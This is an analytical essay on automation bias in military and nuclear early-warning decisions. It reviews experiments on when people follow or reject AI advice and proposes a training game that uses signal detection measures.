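A second source of evidence can help more than a better guess about the first. Suppose a radar has the same error rates as the satellites but errs independently. If it also reports missiles on the quiet night, an attack becomes about 99 percent likely. If it reports nothing when it should have detected them by then, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. Either way, a player who asks for the radar report has learned something useful about oversight.

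Real decision-makers don't know these numbers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article on AI and nuclear deterrence, points out that developers would have to train a warning algorithm on simulated attacks because no large set of real ones exists. A detection rate of 99 percent could therefore only describe how well the algorithm detects simulated attacks. False alarms might also become more common in a crisis, when armed forces are moving. If they were ten times as common, the 98 percent in the example would fall to 84 percent.

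### How to measure the two errors

Researchers usually test how people respond to advice by asking them a question, giving them advice and letting them revise their answer. This method can't detect cases where people miss a problem because a machine didn't alert them to it.

| First answer | After correct advice | After wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right | No reason to change | Switching suggests automation bias |
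| Wrong | Refusing to switch suggests algorithm aversion | The advice supports the person's mistake |

How often people switch to a machine's recommendation can't show whether they trust it too much, since many switches correct a mistake. A single switch to a wrong answer doesn't prove bias either. Someone who follows an adviser that is right 95 percent of the time will occasionally make a mistake by following it, and may still be relying on it as much as they should.

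### Nine thousand people and ten aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had either 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each of ten partly obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy.

An adviser then offered an identification, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was correct. In some rounds, participants received no advice.

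Participants who knew the least about AI and had the least experience with it switched their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The figure rose to 25 percent among those with somewhat more background, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, a little knowledge of AI leads people to rely on it too much, and more knowledge corrects this.

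The evidence for over-reliance is weaker than the curve suggests, because the curve combines good and bad switches. Very few people were at its far end, and only 25 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

Horowitz and Kahn looked at participants who had done poorly during practice and compared how often changing an answer corrected an error with how often it introduced one. The share of changes that corrected an error rose from around 50 percent among those with the least AI background to nearly 70 percent among those with the most. This suggests that people with more background were better at choosing when to follow the advice, though they may also have been better at the task.

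Most participants found the task hard. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53 percent, when guessing would give 50 percent. People who can barely do a task have good reason to listen to an adviser, especially one said to have been tested extensively. Participants had no way of knowing that half of the possible kinds of advice were wrong, which made the advice no more accurate than guessing.

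### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. To look for automation bias, they used only the rounds with AI advice among the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

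| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted rate of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted rates are about twice as high as the raw ones mainly because they count only rounds with wrong advice, roughly half of the total. The raw rates, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, are shares of all the easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was correct. The adjusted rates also account for participants' age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI, but this changes little. Dividing the 20 and 143 mistakes by half the rounds gives about 8 and 18 percent without any adjustment.

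The adjusted rates better measure how often people follow an AI when it is wrong. With margins of error included, they range from 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public. These ranges don't overlap, so Kahn and colleagues have good evidence that the cadets made this mistake less often than the public.

They also conclude that cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice, and that both groups were more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. The counts don't support either conclusion. If correct advice came in half of the rounds, participants kept their first answer in about nine out of ten of those rounds. Most of them can't have been rejecting good advice, because many had apparently already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

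We can roughly estimate how much this matters by assuming that half of the advice was wrong, that first answers were right as often as in practice (77 percent for cadets and 52 percent for the public), and that nobody abandoned a right answer when the AI agreed with it.

| Estimated mistakes | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first, then followed wrong advice | 20 of 199 (10%) | 143 of 414 (35%) |
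| Wrong at first, then rejected correct advice | 30 of 59 (51%) | 304 of 382 (80%) |

On these assumptions, cadets made both kinds of mistake less often than the public. The estimates in the second row could easily be wrong, because practice rounds had no time limit and first answers were probably worse in the real rounds. If only 60 percent of the cadets' first answers were right, their figure in that row would be 72 percent. Kahn and colleagues could resolve this uncertainty by reporting how often people who were wrong at first rejected correct advice. They acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

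Rejecting good advice from an automated system can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Why the cadets made fewer mistakes

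Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI probably helped. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and the cadets knew considerably more about it than the public did. They were also more enthusiastic about its benefits but more worried about its dangers, and less likely to think it was more accurate than people.

The best sign that the cadets had learned to calibrate their trust is that they switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had completed extensive testing as when told it was still in testing. The young people in the public sample hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. The well-tested adviser was no more accurate in the experiment, but the cadets couldn't know that, and a record of testing is a sensible reason to trust a system.

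Skill at the task is a strong alternative explanation for the gap. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public was close to guessing, and people who can see the answer for themselves need less advice. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, which suggests that skill isn't the whole explanation. But a score out of five is a crude measure of skill, so adjusting for it may not remove much of the difference in skill between the groups.

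The cadets also answered three years after the public, in May 2025 rather than 2022, and by then many more people had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. That may be true of the average person, but the comparison is with university-educated people under 26, who have probably changed more than most.

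The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, so they may have differed from the public before their training began. All attended an American academy and 72 percent were men, whereas the public sample came from nine countries and was 43 percent male. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part. After controlling for other factors, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which casts some doubt on the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. But Kahn and colleagues tested for a steady rise or fall with AI background, so they would have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey.

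How much effort people make could also matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews experiments on AI advice and finds that automation bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. Many of the experiments that did find automation bias paid online workers to judge things they knew and cared little about. Future officers have more reason than most people to take decisions about aircraft seriously.

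The cadets were probably better than the public at resisting wrong advice, but the reason is unknown. West Point could measure how much training contributes by randomly assigning half of a class to take a lesson on AI errors before the aircraft task and the rest to take it afterwards.

### Labels that made no difference

For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in charge of a simulated remote-controlled gun. In each of 12 video clips, a stranger approached or walked past friendly soldiers, and the trainee had about 20 seconds to decide whether to shoot. The rules allowed shooting only after "positive identification" of hostile intent. In some clips the stranger held either a rifle or a camera, and in others either a gun or a phone.

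Some clips carried labels like those an object-detection AI would produce, and some of these labels were wrong. The labels only identified what was on the screen, not whether shooting was right. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on the trainees' decisions. Dobos and colleagues conclude that people may ignore such a system, a possibility that both optimists and pessimists about military AI tend to overlook.

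The trainees did need help in the clearer of the two scenes. Dobos and colleagues' statistical model implies that they made the right decision there about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29 percent when he had a camera, which means they usually shot the person with the camera. A correct label could have prevented some of these mistakes, but the model doesn't test whether labels mattered more in the camera clips. The study could also have missed a modest benefit from correct labels. In the same scene, an increase in the overall rate of right decisions from about 70 to 78 percent would still have been within the margin of error.

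Across the clips, labels were wrong as often as they were right, so it made sense to ignore them. The researchers had also told the trainees that labels could be wrong, which they suggest is one reason for the result. An aid that gave ethical advice might have more influence. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, describes a drone-operator training scenario in which people accepted an AI's advice more readily when it followed ethical principles.

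### Advice that people cannot check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found the opposite of what the Australian researchers found. Holbrook's team reminded 135 participants that a mistake could kill children, then showed them eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image later came back without its symbol. Participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried, hear a humanlike robot's opinion, answer again and decide whether to fire a missile.

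The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but their answers after the robot disagreed were right only 53.8 percent of the time. They reversed wrong answers more often than right ones, so they weren't following the robot blindly. If they had reversed the same number of answers at random, accuracy would have fallen to about 46 percent. Participants who changed their minds had been less sure of their first answer than those who kept it.

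This robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Such a warning therefore isn't enough to make people ignore an AI, and it probably wasn't the main reason the Australian trainees ignored the labels. A better explanation is that the trainees could keep looking at the stranger, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a fading memory to go on.

| Study | What people could check | Effect of wrong or random advice |
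|---|---|---|
| Dobos and colleagues | The person on the screen | No detectable change |
| Kahn and colleagues | An aircraft, for seconds, against a guide | 8% of cadets' answers and 18% of the public's changed for the worse |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Nothing except their memory | 58% of identifications reversed when the robot disagreed |

The percentages measure different things, and the studies also differed in their participants and in whether the adviser had a face and a voice. People switched slightly more often in the harder rounds of Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, which gives the explanation some support from within a single study. Researchers could test it properly by repeating the robot experiment and letting half of the participants look at the marked images again.

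Fewer experiments have tested AI advice in a crisis game. In one simulation, national security decision-makers from across the United States faced a domestic emergency with different kinds of AI involvement. According to an abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, they became wary and reluctant to act assertively when AI tools were shaping key developments, but not when AI was absent or only assisted human analysts. Their level of training influenced the effect. Such wariness is a different problem from accepting or rejecting a recommendation, because a player who distrusts the whole situation may delay every decision, including good ones. In the European Leadership Network's workshop, participants reported trusting the AI mainly when it agreed with them, but nobody recorded whether the AI was right.

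### From an aircraft to a missile warning

The aircraft task is fairly similar to the work of an officer in a warning centre, who also has to classify something quickly from incomplete information and a machine's assessment. It is much less like a president's decision, which depends on allies, enemies and the consequences of each possible response. Horowitz and Kahn chose the task partly because fairly junior personnel would do it.

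Even for the officer, the task leaves out the hardest part of the opening example, which is judging how likely an attack is in the first place. Participants could identify an aircraft by the shape of its wings without considering how likely an enemy aircraft was that day. For a missile warning, that likelihood can matter as much as the alarm itself, so a cadet could identify every aircraft correctly and still believe an alarm when an attack was unlikely. *AI-nuclear integration* describes an early-warning experiment that is closer to the nuclear case.

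The officer also can't see the missile. If people rely on advice most when they can't check it, they should rely on it more for a missile warning than they did for an aircraft. Petrov had more information than most people would, because he knew the software and could consult the satellite picture.

Real systems are also wrong much less often than the advisers in these experiments, which might make their users more prone to automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. People who have repeatedly seen a system give correct answers have little reason to check the next one. After a failure, they may instead trust the system too little, since trust in an AI teammate tends to fall quickly and recover slowly, according to *From testbeds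 to high-stakes work*. Partly for this reason, the researchers featured in Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) recommend testing people with good, mediocre and poor AI. The aircraft, battlefield and robot experiments tested people only with poor AI.

Officers also face far worse consequences for a mistake than survey participants do, and it is unclear whether this makes them rely on a machine more or less. Fear of a mistake could make them check its advice more carefully. It could also tempt them to share the blame with the machine, which Dobos and colleagues call moral buffering.

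A game could test the missing skill by asking players to estimate the chance of an attack before and after an alarm, on quiet nights and during crises, with the system's error rates on the screen. In the opening example, players who understood the alarm would give estimates near 9 percent after an alarm on the quiet night and near 98 percent after one during the crisis. Players who had only learned to be suspicious would give low estimates both times.

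### What a person's approval guarantees

The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, to keep people involved in every essential step of a president's decision on nuclear use, from supplying the information to carrying out the order. This guarantees that a person can stop the process and that somebody is responsible for the decision, but it can't guarantee that this person has the time, the independent information or the confidence to disagree with a machine.

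Suppose a system gives a wrong recommendation once in 100 cases. An officer with separate sources who catches four out of five of these errors would let through one error in 500 cases. An officer who sees only the system's summary might catch almost none, and adding a second officer with the same summary would give very little extra protection. People were involved at every stage of the near-boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026, which *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) uses to show the limits of human control.

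Time pressure can make human approval meaningless even when the person is willing to check. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers a fighter pilot who supervises armed drones and receives a list of targets during combat. If the AI has wrongly tagged a civilian aircraft as an enemy, the pilot might overlook the error in the rush.

An organisation can also require people to rely on a system too much. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to check targets from Lavender were probably wrong. They think the outcomes reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept before a strike. An operator who follows such a rule correctly can approve a wrong target without any automation bias, and training the operator to be more sceptical would not change the rule.

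Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, using cases that include Army and Navy air defence, that automation bias can cause even knowledgeable people to make obvious mistakes. They recommend training together with changes to design and procedures. A crisis game could let players compare these remedies. Some teams would decide whether to approve an AI's recommendation from its summary alone, while others would also receive the radar data and a rule requiring one member to look for a reason to refuse. If the second set of teams caught more false alarms without rejecting more real ones, players would have seen a human in the loop improve decisions.

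## Whether meeting a machine's failure in play improves judgment

The main result of an undergraduate thesis by Tao Burga is that people who saw an AI adviser fail in one simulated nuclear crisis were much less likely to follow its wrong advice in a later one. This is the most direct evidence that a crisis game could protect players from automation bias. But the final test contained only wrong advice, so it could not distinguish people who had learned to judge the AI well from those who had stopped believing it altogether.

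### Five crises with North Korea

*Tao Burga*, a profile from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the project, which Burga carried out at Brown University, as a comparison of people and language models. According to Burga's summary, *AI-nuclear integration*, each of 113 participants faced five crises between the United States and North Korea and read 25 early-warning indicators for each. One indicator might report nothing abnormal, while another might report that communications had suddenly gone almost silent, perhaps because commanders had switched to secure channels before an attack. For each crisis, participants had 105 seconds, or about four seconds per indicator, to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

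Some participants saw only the indicators. Others also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, although Burga had manipulated it. The first four crises were practice, and after each decision participants learned whether North Korea had launched. For one group, the AI's assessments roughly matched the outcomes of all four practice crises. For another, the AI once gave an absurdly high risk in a calm situation.

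In the fifth crisis, the indicators again looked fairly calm, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended striking first.

| Group | AI's record in practice | Launched in the fifth crisis | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable AI | Right four times | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI that had failed | Right three times, wrong once | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |
| No AI | None | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |

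The numbers of people are reconstructed from Burga's percentages. They are the only whole numbers that produce those percentages and add up to 113.

The results are uncertain because so few people launched. If the AI had no effect, a gap as large as the one between the group with the reliable AI and the group with no AI would occur about one time in 30. But if two of the 11 people who launched had held back, that gap would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. Seeing the AI fail reduced the launch rate by about 22 percentage points, though the true reduction could plausibly be from 5 to 40 points.

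Burga found no significant difference in launch rates between people who had seen the AI fail and people who had no AI, and concludes that the failure "effectively inoculated" participants. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the two groups' true launch rates could differ by about 13 percentage points in either direction. Burga does call the evidence for this kind of training tentative.

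### Reasons to follow a wrong AI

The AI's assessment used the same 25 indicators that participants could read, so it added no new evidence. Participants who had weighed the indicators carefully had little reason to change their minds. But those who had skimmed them at four seconds each could reasonably think that an assessment from an AI with a perfect record was better than their own.

Across the five crises, people tended to launch once they put the chance of an attack above about 61 percent. The AI's estimate was 67 percent, so someone who accepted it was likely to launch. Because the AI also recommended a strike, the experiment can't separate the effect of the estimate from that of the recommendation. A game could usefully teach players to question the two separately. A player can accept the estimate and still refuse to launch, because there is a one-in-three chance that no attack is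 coming and that launching would start a nuclear war.

People who had seen the AI fail were probably right to trust it less. A simple statistical rule for estimating reliability from a few trials (add one success and one failure to the record) gives about 83 percent for an adviser that was right four times out of four, and 67 percent for one that was right three times. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a study of how people use automated advice, cites earlier work suggesting that automation less than about 70 to 75 percent reliable can be worse than none. Ignoring an AI that has failed in one of four crises may therefore be good judgment. The same study reports that people often underestimate how reliable imperfect automation is, so players could easily trust a better system too little.

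Unlike the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues, Burga's had no group with a human adviser, and Burga acknowledges that participants might have followed a credible human analyst just as readily. Without that comparison, Burga can't say whether people trusted the AI because it was a machine or because it had a good record. The distinction matters less for training, since experience of an adviser's mistakes might help in either case.

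Burga also gave the crises to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without an AI adviser, neither launched in the fifth crisis. With the reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 explained the decision without mentioning the adviser and wrote that the indicators themselves looked dangerous. Both models are long out of date, but the result suggests a risk in using one AI to check another, because a model that has read a wrong assessment may repeat it in what looks like an independent opinion. Burga recommends keeping such systems separate and training them differently.

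### Warier or more discerning

A player who rejects more wrong alerts after a game may have learned to tell right alerts from wrong ones, or may only have become harder to convince. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology and engineering, separates these. Let H be the share of right alerts that a player accepts and F the share of wrong alerts that the player accepts. Then:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
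- Bias: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It turns 10 percent into about −1.28, 40 percent into about −0.25, 50 percent into 0, 60 percent into about 0.25 and 90 percent into about 1.28. A player with a d′ of zero can't tell right alerts from wrong ones, and a higher d′ means better discernment. A player with a negative c accepts alerts readily, while one with a positive c is reluctant to accept them.

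Suppose that before a game, a player accepts 90 percent of right alerts and 40 percent of wrong ones. The player's sensitivity (the ability to tell right alerts from wrong ones) is 1.28 + 0.25, or about 1.53. After the game, the player accepts only 10 percent of wrong alerts, but also only 60 percent of right ones. Sensitivity is now 0.25 + 1.28, which is the same, so the player accepts fewer wrong alerts only because they have become warier of all alerts.

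The last two columns of this table apply these rates to the invented warning system from the discussion of automation bias, in which 9 percent of alarms on quiet nights and 98 percent of alarms in a crisis were real.

| Player | H | F | d′ | c | Mistakes in 1,000 alarms on quiet nights | Mistakes in 1,000 alarms in crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 | 373 | 106 |
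| Warier afterwards | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | +0.51 | 127 | 394 |
| More discerning afterwards | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The warier player makes far fewer mistakes on quiet nights but nearly four times as many in crises. The more discerning player does well in both. If the game were tested only on false alarms, the two players would get identical scores.

Wariness can still be worthwhile. If accepting an alert means launching missiles, most people would rather dismiss some real alarms than start a war by mistake. If accepting it means asking the radar crew for a report or telling a superior, dismissing real alarms does great harm and has little benefit. A designer therefore has to decide which action players should become more reluctant to take. A clear instruction, without a game, might be enough to make them reluctant to launch.

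Burga didn't test whether people would act on a correct warning, and the result could change how we interpret the fall in launches from 31.4 to 9.1 percent. Suppose that 80 percent of people with the reliable AI would have acted on a correct warning. If seeing a failure cut that share to about 50 percent, sensitivity would not have improved. If the share stayed at 80 percent, sensitivity would have risen from about 1.3 to 2.2, a large improvement.

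The existing data may contain part of the answer. Burga randomized the order of the practice crises, so some people would have seen the AI fail before they reached a crisis in which its warning was right. If those people still raised their estimates after that warning, they had not simply started ignoring the AI.

### Failures aboard a simulated spacecraft

Experiments with a simulated spacecraft come closer to measuring discernment, because they recorded what people checked. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students supervise a life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault, and students could check the diagnosis against gauges and graphs before accepting or rejecting it. Before taking part, they had spent about four hours learning to find faults by themselves and had to pass a test of this skill.

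For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. It then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before another wrong one. The other students saw the same number of correct diagnoses without the early failure. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis (20.4 percent), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5 percent). These counts are also small, but the pattern is close to Burga's in a quite different task.

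The early failure also led students to check readings more thoroughly. Among those who used the aid for the full two hours, students who had seen it fail checked 97.4 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0 percent for the others. Students rated the aid as much less trustworthy after its failure, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for that one mistake, but the difference in checking lasted even as trust recovered.

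This is encouraging for a game about human oversight. Students who open the right gauges can find out whether the aid is correct, so more checking should help them catch wrong diagnoses without rejecting right ones. Reichenbach and colleagues don't report how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so better discernment is likely but unproven.

Checking did not always help. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every gauge they needed. Four of these five could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three of the four said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. They had apparently opened the gauges without paying enough attention to the readings. A rule that an officer must look at the radar before approving an AI's warning could fail in the same way. In a game, players could write down what the radar shows before they see the AI's conclusion.

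In the spacecraft experiment, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses from the aid made no more errors than those who had seen only five. Seeing even one failure seemed to matter more than the number of successes. But a two-hour experiment can't rule out an effect that builds up over a career, and Burga suggests that months or years of good experience with a real system could make its failure almost unbelievable.

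### Being told and finding out

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) analysed data from 23 engineering students in an earlier spacecraft experiment. All of them had heard during training that the aid might fail and that they should check the system, but only about half saw it fail. For that half, the aid missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter gave them feedback on the faults they had detected. For the others, the aid detected every fault.

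In the main task, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Eighty percent of the students who had only heard about failures also missed it, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced them. Practice with the same kind of failure had helped far more than a general warning, which had done very little. This result is directly relevant to the premise that play teaches more than reading or watching.

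The comparison still favours practice more than a fair test would. The warning was brief, whereas a good article could describe a particular failure, explain why people overlooked it and ask readers what they would have checked. The students without practice also caught up quickly. When the aid missed another fault later in the same session, 22 percent of them overlooked it, almost the same as the 18 percent among those with practice. They had apparently learned from one failure on the job what the others had learned in training, though learning from a real failure would be dangerous in a nuclear warning centre.

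Practice with missed faults taught students to look for faults when the aid reported none, but not to question its diagnoses. At the end, the aid detected a fault but gave the wrong cause, and 74 percent of all students followed that diagnosis. Those who had practised with missed faults did no better than the rest. In an experiment from 2006 that Bahner and colleagues describe, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but it did not make them more watchful when the aid reported nothing.

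In Burga's study, the practice failure and the final test were both false alarms from the same AI, and the indicators looked calm both times. People who had learned only that this AI exaggerates threats would have passed. The result is not evidence that they would have noticed a real attack that the AI missed, or a real missile that it attributed to the wrong country. Burga recommends training with different kinds of AI failure, and the spacecraft experiments support this recommendation.

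*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of research up to 2010 by Parasuraman and Manzey, is more pessimistic. It concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. This conflicts less than it appears to with the spacecraft experiments, which Manzey also worked on. In those experiments, practice with failures considerably reduced some kinds of error but didn't eliminate them, and it didn't reduce others. A game designer could hope to reduce automation bias but should not promise to eliminate it.

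### Whether experts need the lesson

Sixty-eight percent of Burga's participants reported no significant relevant expertise, but a study of radiologists suggests that an AI's good record can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

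When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones. Experience helped, but the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong.

People learn from a wrong suggestion only if they recognise it as wrong, which may explain why coming across wrong suggestions repeatedly did not protect the radiologists. Participants in Burga's practice crises learned what North Korea had done, and the students in the 2008 spacecraft experiment got feedback on the faults they had missed. A game that includes AI errors without revealing them could make players trust the AI more, because every unnoticed error would look like another success.

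### Suspicion as a side effect

Games about misinformation have a similar problem, and researchers disagree about whether these games make players more discerning or only more suspicious. In Bad News, players gain followers by spreading disinformation on an imitation social network. In Harmony Square, they stir up conflict in a small neighbourhood. The idea is that people who have used the tricks will recognise them later.

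*Countering disinformation through games*, a report by AKO Storytelling Institute with the research organisation More in Common, warns that games that ask players to judge whether information is accurate can backfire. Citing a 2023 paper by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, it raises the concern that players may come to suspect all information. It also notes, citing Pfänder and Altay, that media literacy teaching has focused more on spotting falsehoods than on helping people accept true information, especially when it challenges their beliefs.

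An evaluation can easily miss this effect. Suppose players accept 80 percent of true headlines and 40 percent of false ones before a game, and 60 and 20 percent afterwards. A test of only false headlines would show half as many mistakes after the game. With true headlines included, d′, a measure of how well players distinguish true headlines from false ones, is about 1.1 both times.

Frequent players, the people a public game reaches most easily, may need this lesson least. AKO Storytelling Institute reports that a third of people in Britain who play video games daily are very confident that they can spot disinformation, more than four times the rate among non-players. Among daily players, 44 percent think that secret groups certainly or probably control world events, compared with 15 percent of non-players. Playing games probably isn't the cause, since heavy players also differ in age, sex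 and where they get their news. But a game whose main message is that official warning systems can't be trusted might confirm what some of these players already believe.

Games designed to correct errors of judgment offer a more hopeful precedent. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported that such games reduced several common biases more than instructional videos did, and that players still showed improvement at least two months later. Unlike the videos, the games gave people practice and personal feedback. The biases included confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what you already think. Someone who has learned to look for contrary evidence might also do so when judging an AI's recommendation, but the experiments didn't test this.

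### What would have to carry over

A public game can't train people on the systems they will later use, so its lesson has to transfer to other AI systems. The spacecraft results make this look difficult, because students who had caught an aid missing faults didn't become more careful about the same aid's diagnoses. A player who has caught an error by a fictional missile-warning system may not think of that error when a chatbot misidentifies a ship's cargo.

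Bahner and colleagues point out that this narrowness is partly a virtue, because someone with well-calibrated trust should distinguish a machine's reliable functions from its unreliable ones and not reject the whole system after one mistake. They contrast their results with an older study by Muir and Moray, in which distrust did spread from one function of a system to others. In a game, players whose distrust spreads may reject good systems because a fictional one failed, while players whose distrust stays narrow may learn nothing they can use elsewhere.

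The most useful thing players could carry over from a game would be a habit of checking. Players with this habit would ask how often an unfamiliar AI had been wrong, what evidence it used and whether another source could confirm its answer, and they would rely on it if it passed these checks. Players who had learned only suspicion would reject the AI whatever its record. Researchers would have to test players with a good system as well as a bad one to tell the two groups apart.

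### A game with real and false alarms

A designer who wants to teach this habit can give players plenty of false alarms without making the warning system unreliable, by including only the nights with alarms and telling players how many nights were skipped. With the invented warning system in the table, ten alarms on quiet nights and ten during crises would include about eleven real and nine false.

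If tension predicts whether an alarm is real, players could do well by believing every alarm in a crisis and none on a quiet night. This rule is better than always believing or always doubting, but it lets players ignore other evidence. Some alarms should come when tension is moderate and a radar report or a call to the other side would show whether the alarm is real. A few attacks should produce no alarm, because players who see a system fail only through false alarms may never learn to notice what it has missed.

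Players should first practise reading the evidence without the AI, because they can't use a radar report to correct it unless they can interpret the report themselves. This practice might matter as much as seeing the AI fail. In the 2010 spacecraft experiment, about 20 percent of the students who hadn't seen a failure followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 74 percent of all students in the 2008 one. The experiments differed in several ways, but the later one admitted only students who had passed a test of finding faults themselves.

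After each alarm, the game should show what really happened and how likely an attack was given the evidence available at the time. Otherwise a player who sensibly believed a 98 percent alarm that turned out to be false might conclude that believing it was a mistake. The game should also record the player's estimate of the likelihood of an attack separately from the player's decision.

A game with ten right and ten wrong alerts can measure how much a group of players has improved, but not how well any one player tells right alerts from wrong ones. For a player with a d′ (the measure of that skill) of 1.53, the margin of error would be about ±1.3. An app that rated individual players as good at judging AI after 20 alerts would give them false confidence.

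To find out whether the lesson lasts and transfers, researchers could randomly assign people to play with an AI that sometimes fails, play with one that never does, or read an account of the same failures. A month later, everyone would use a different system that gives both right and wrong advice, such as one that forecasts floods. If seeing failures still cut the acceptance of wrong advice from 30 to 10 percent, about 60 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If the effect had shrunk to a fall from 30 to 20 percent, which is more likely after a month and with an unfamiliar system, the researchers would need nearly 300 per group, whereas Burga's groups had about 40.
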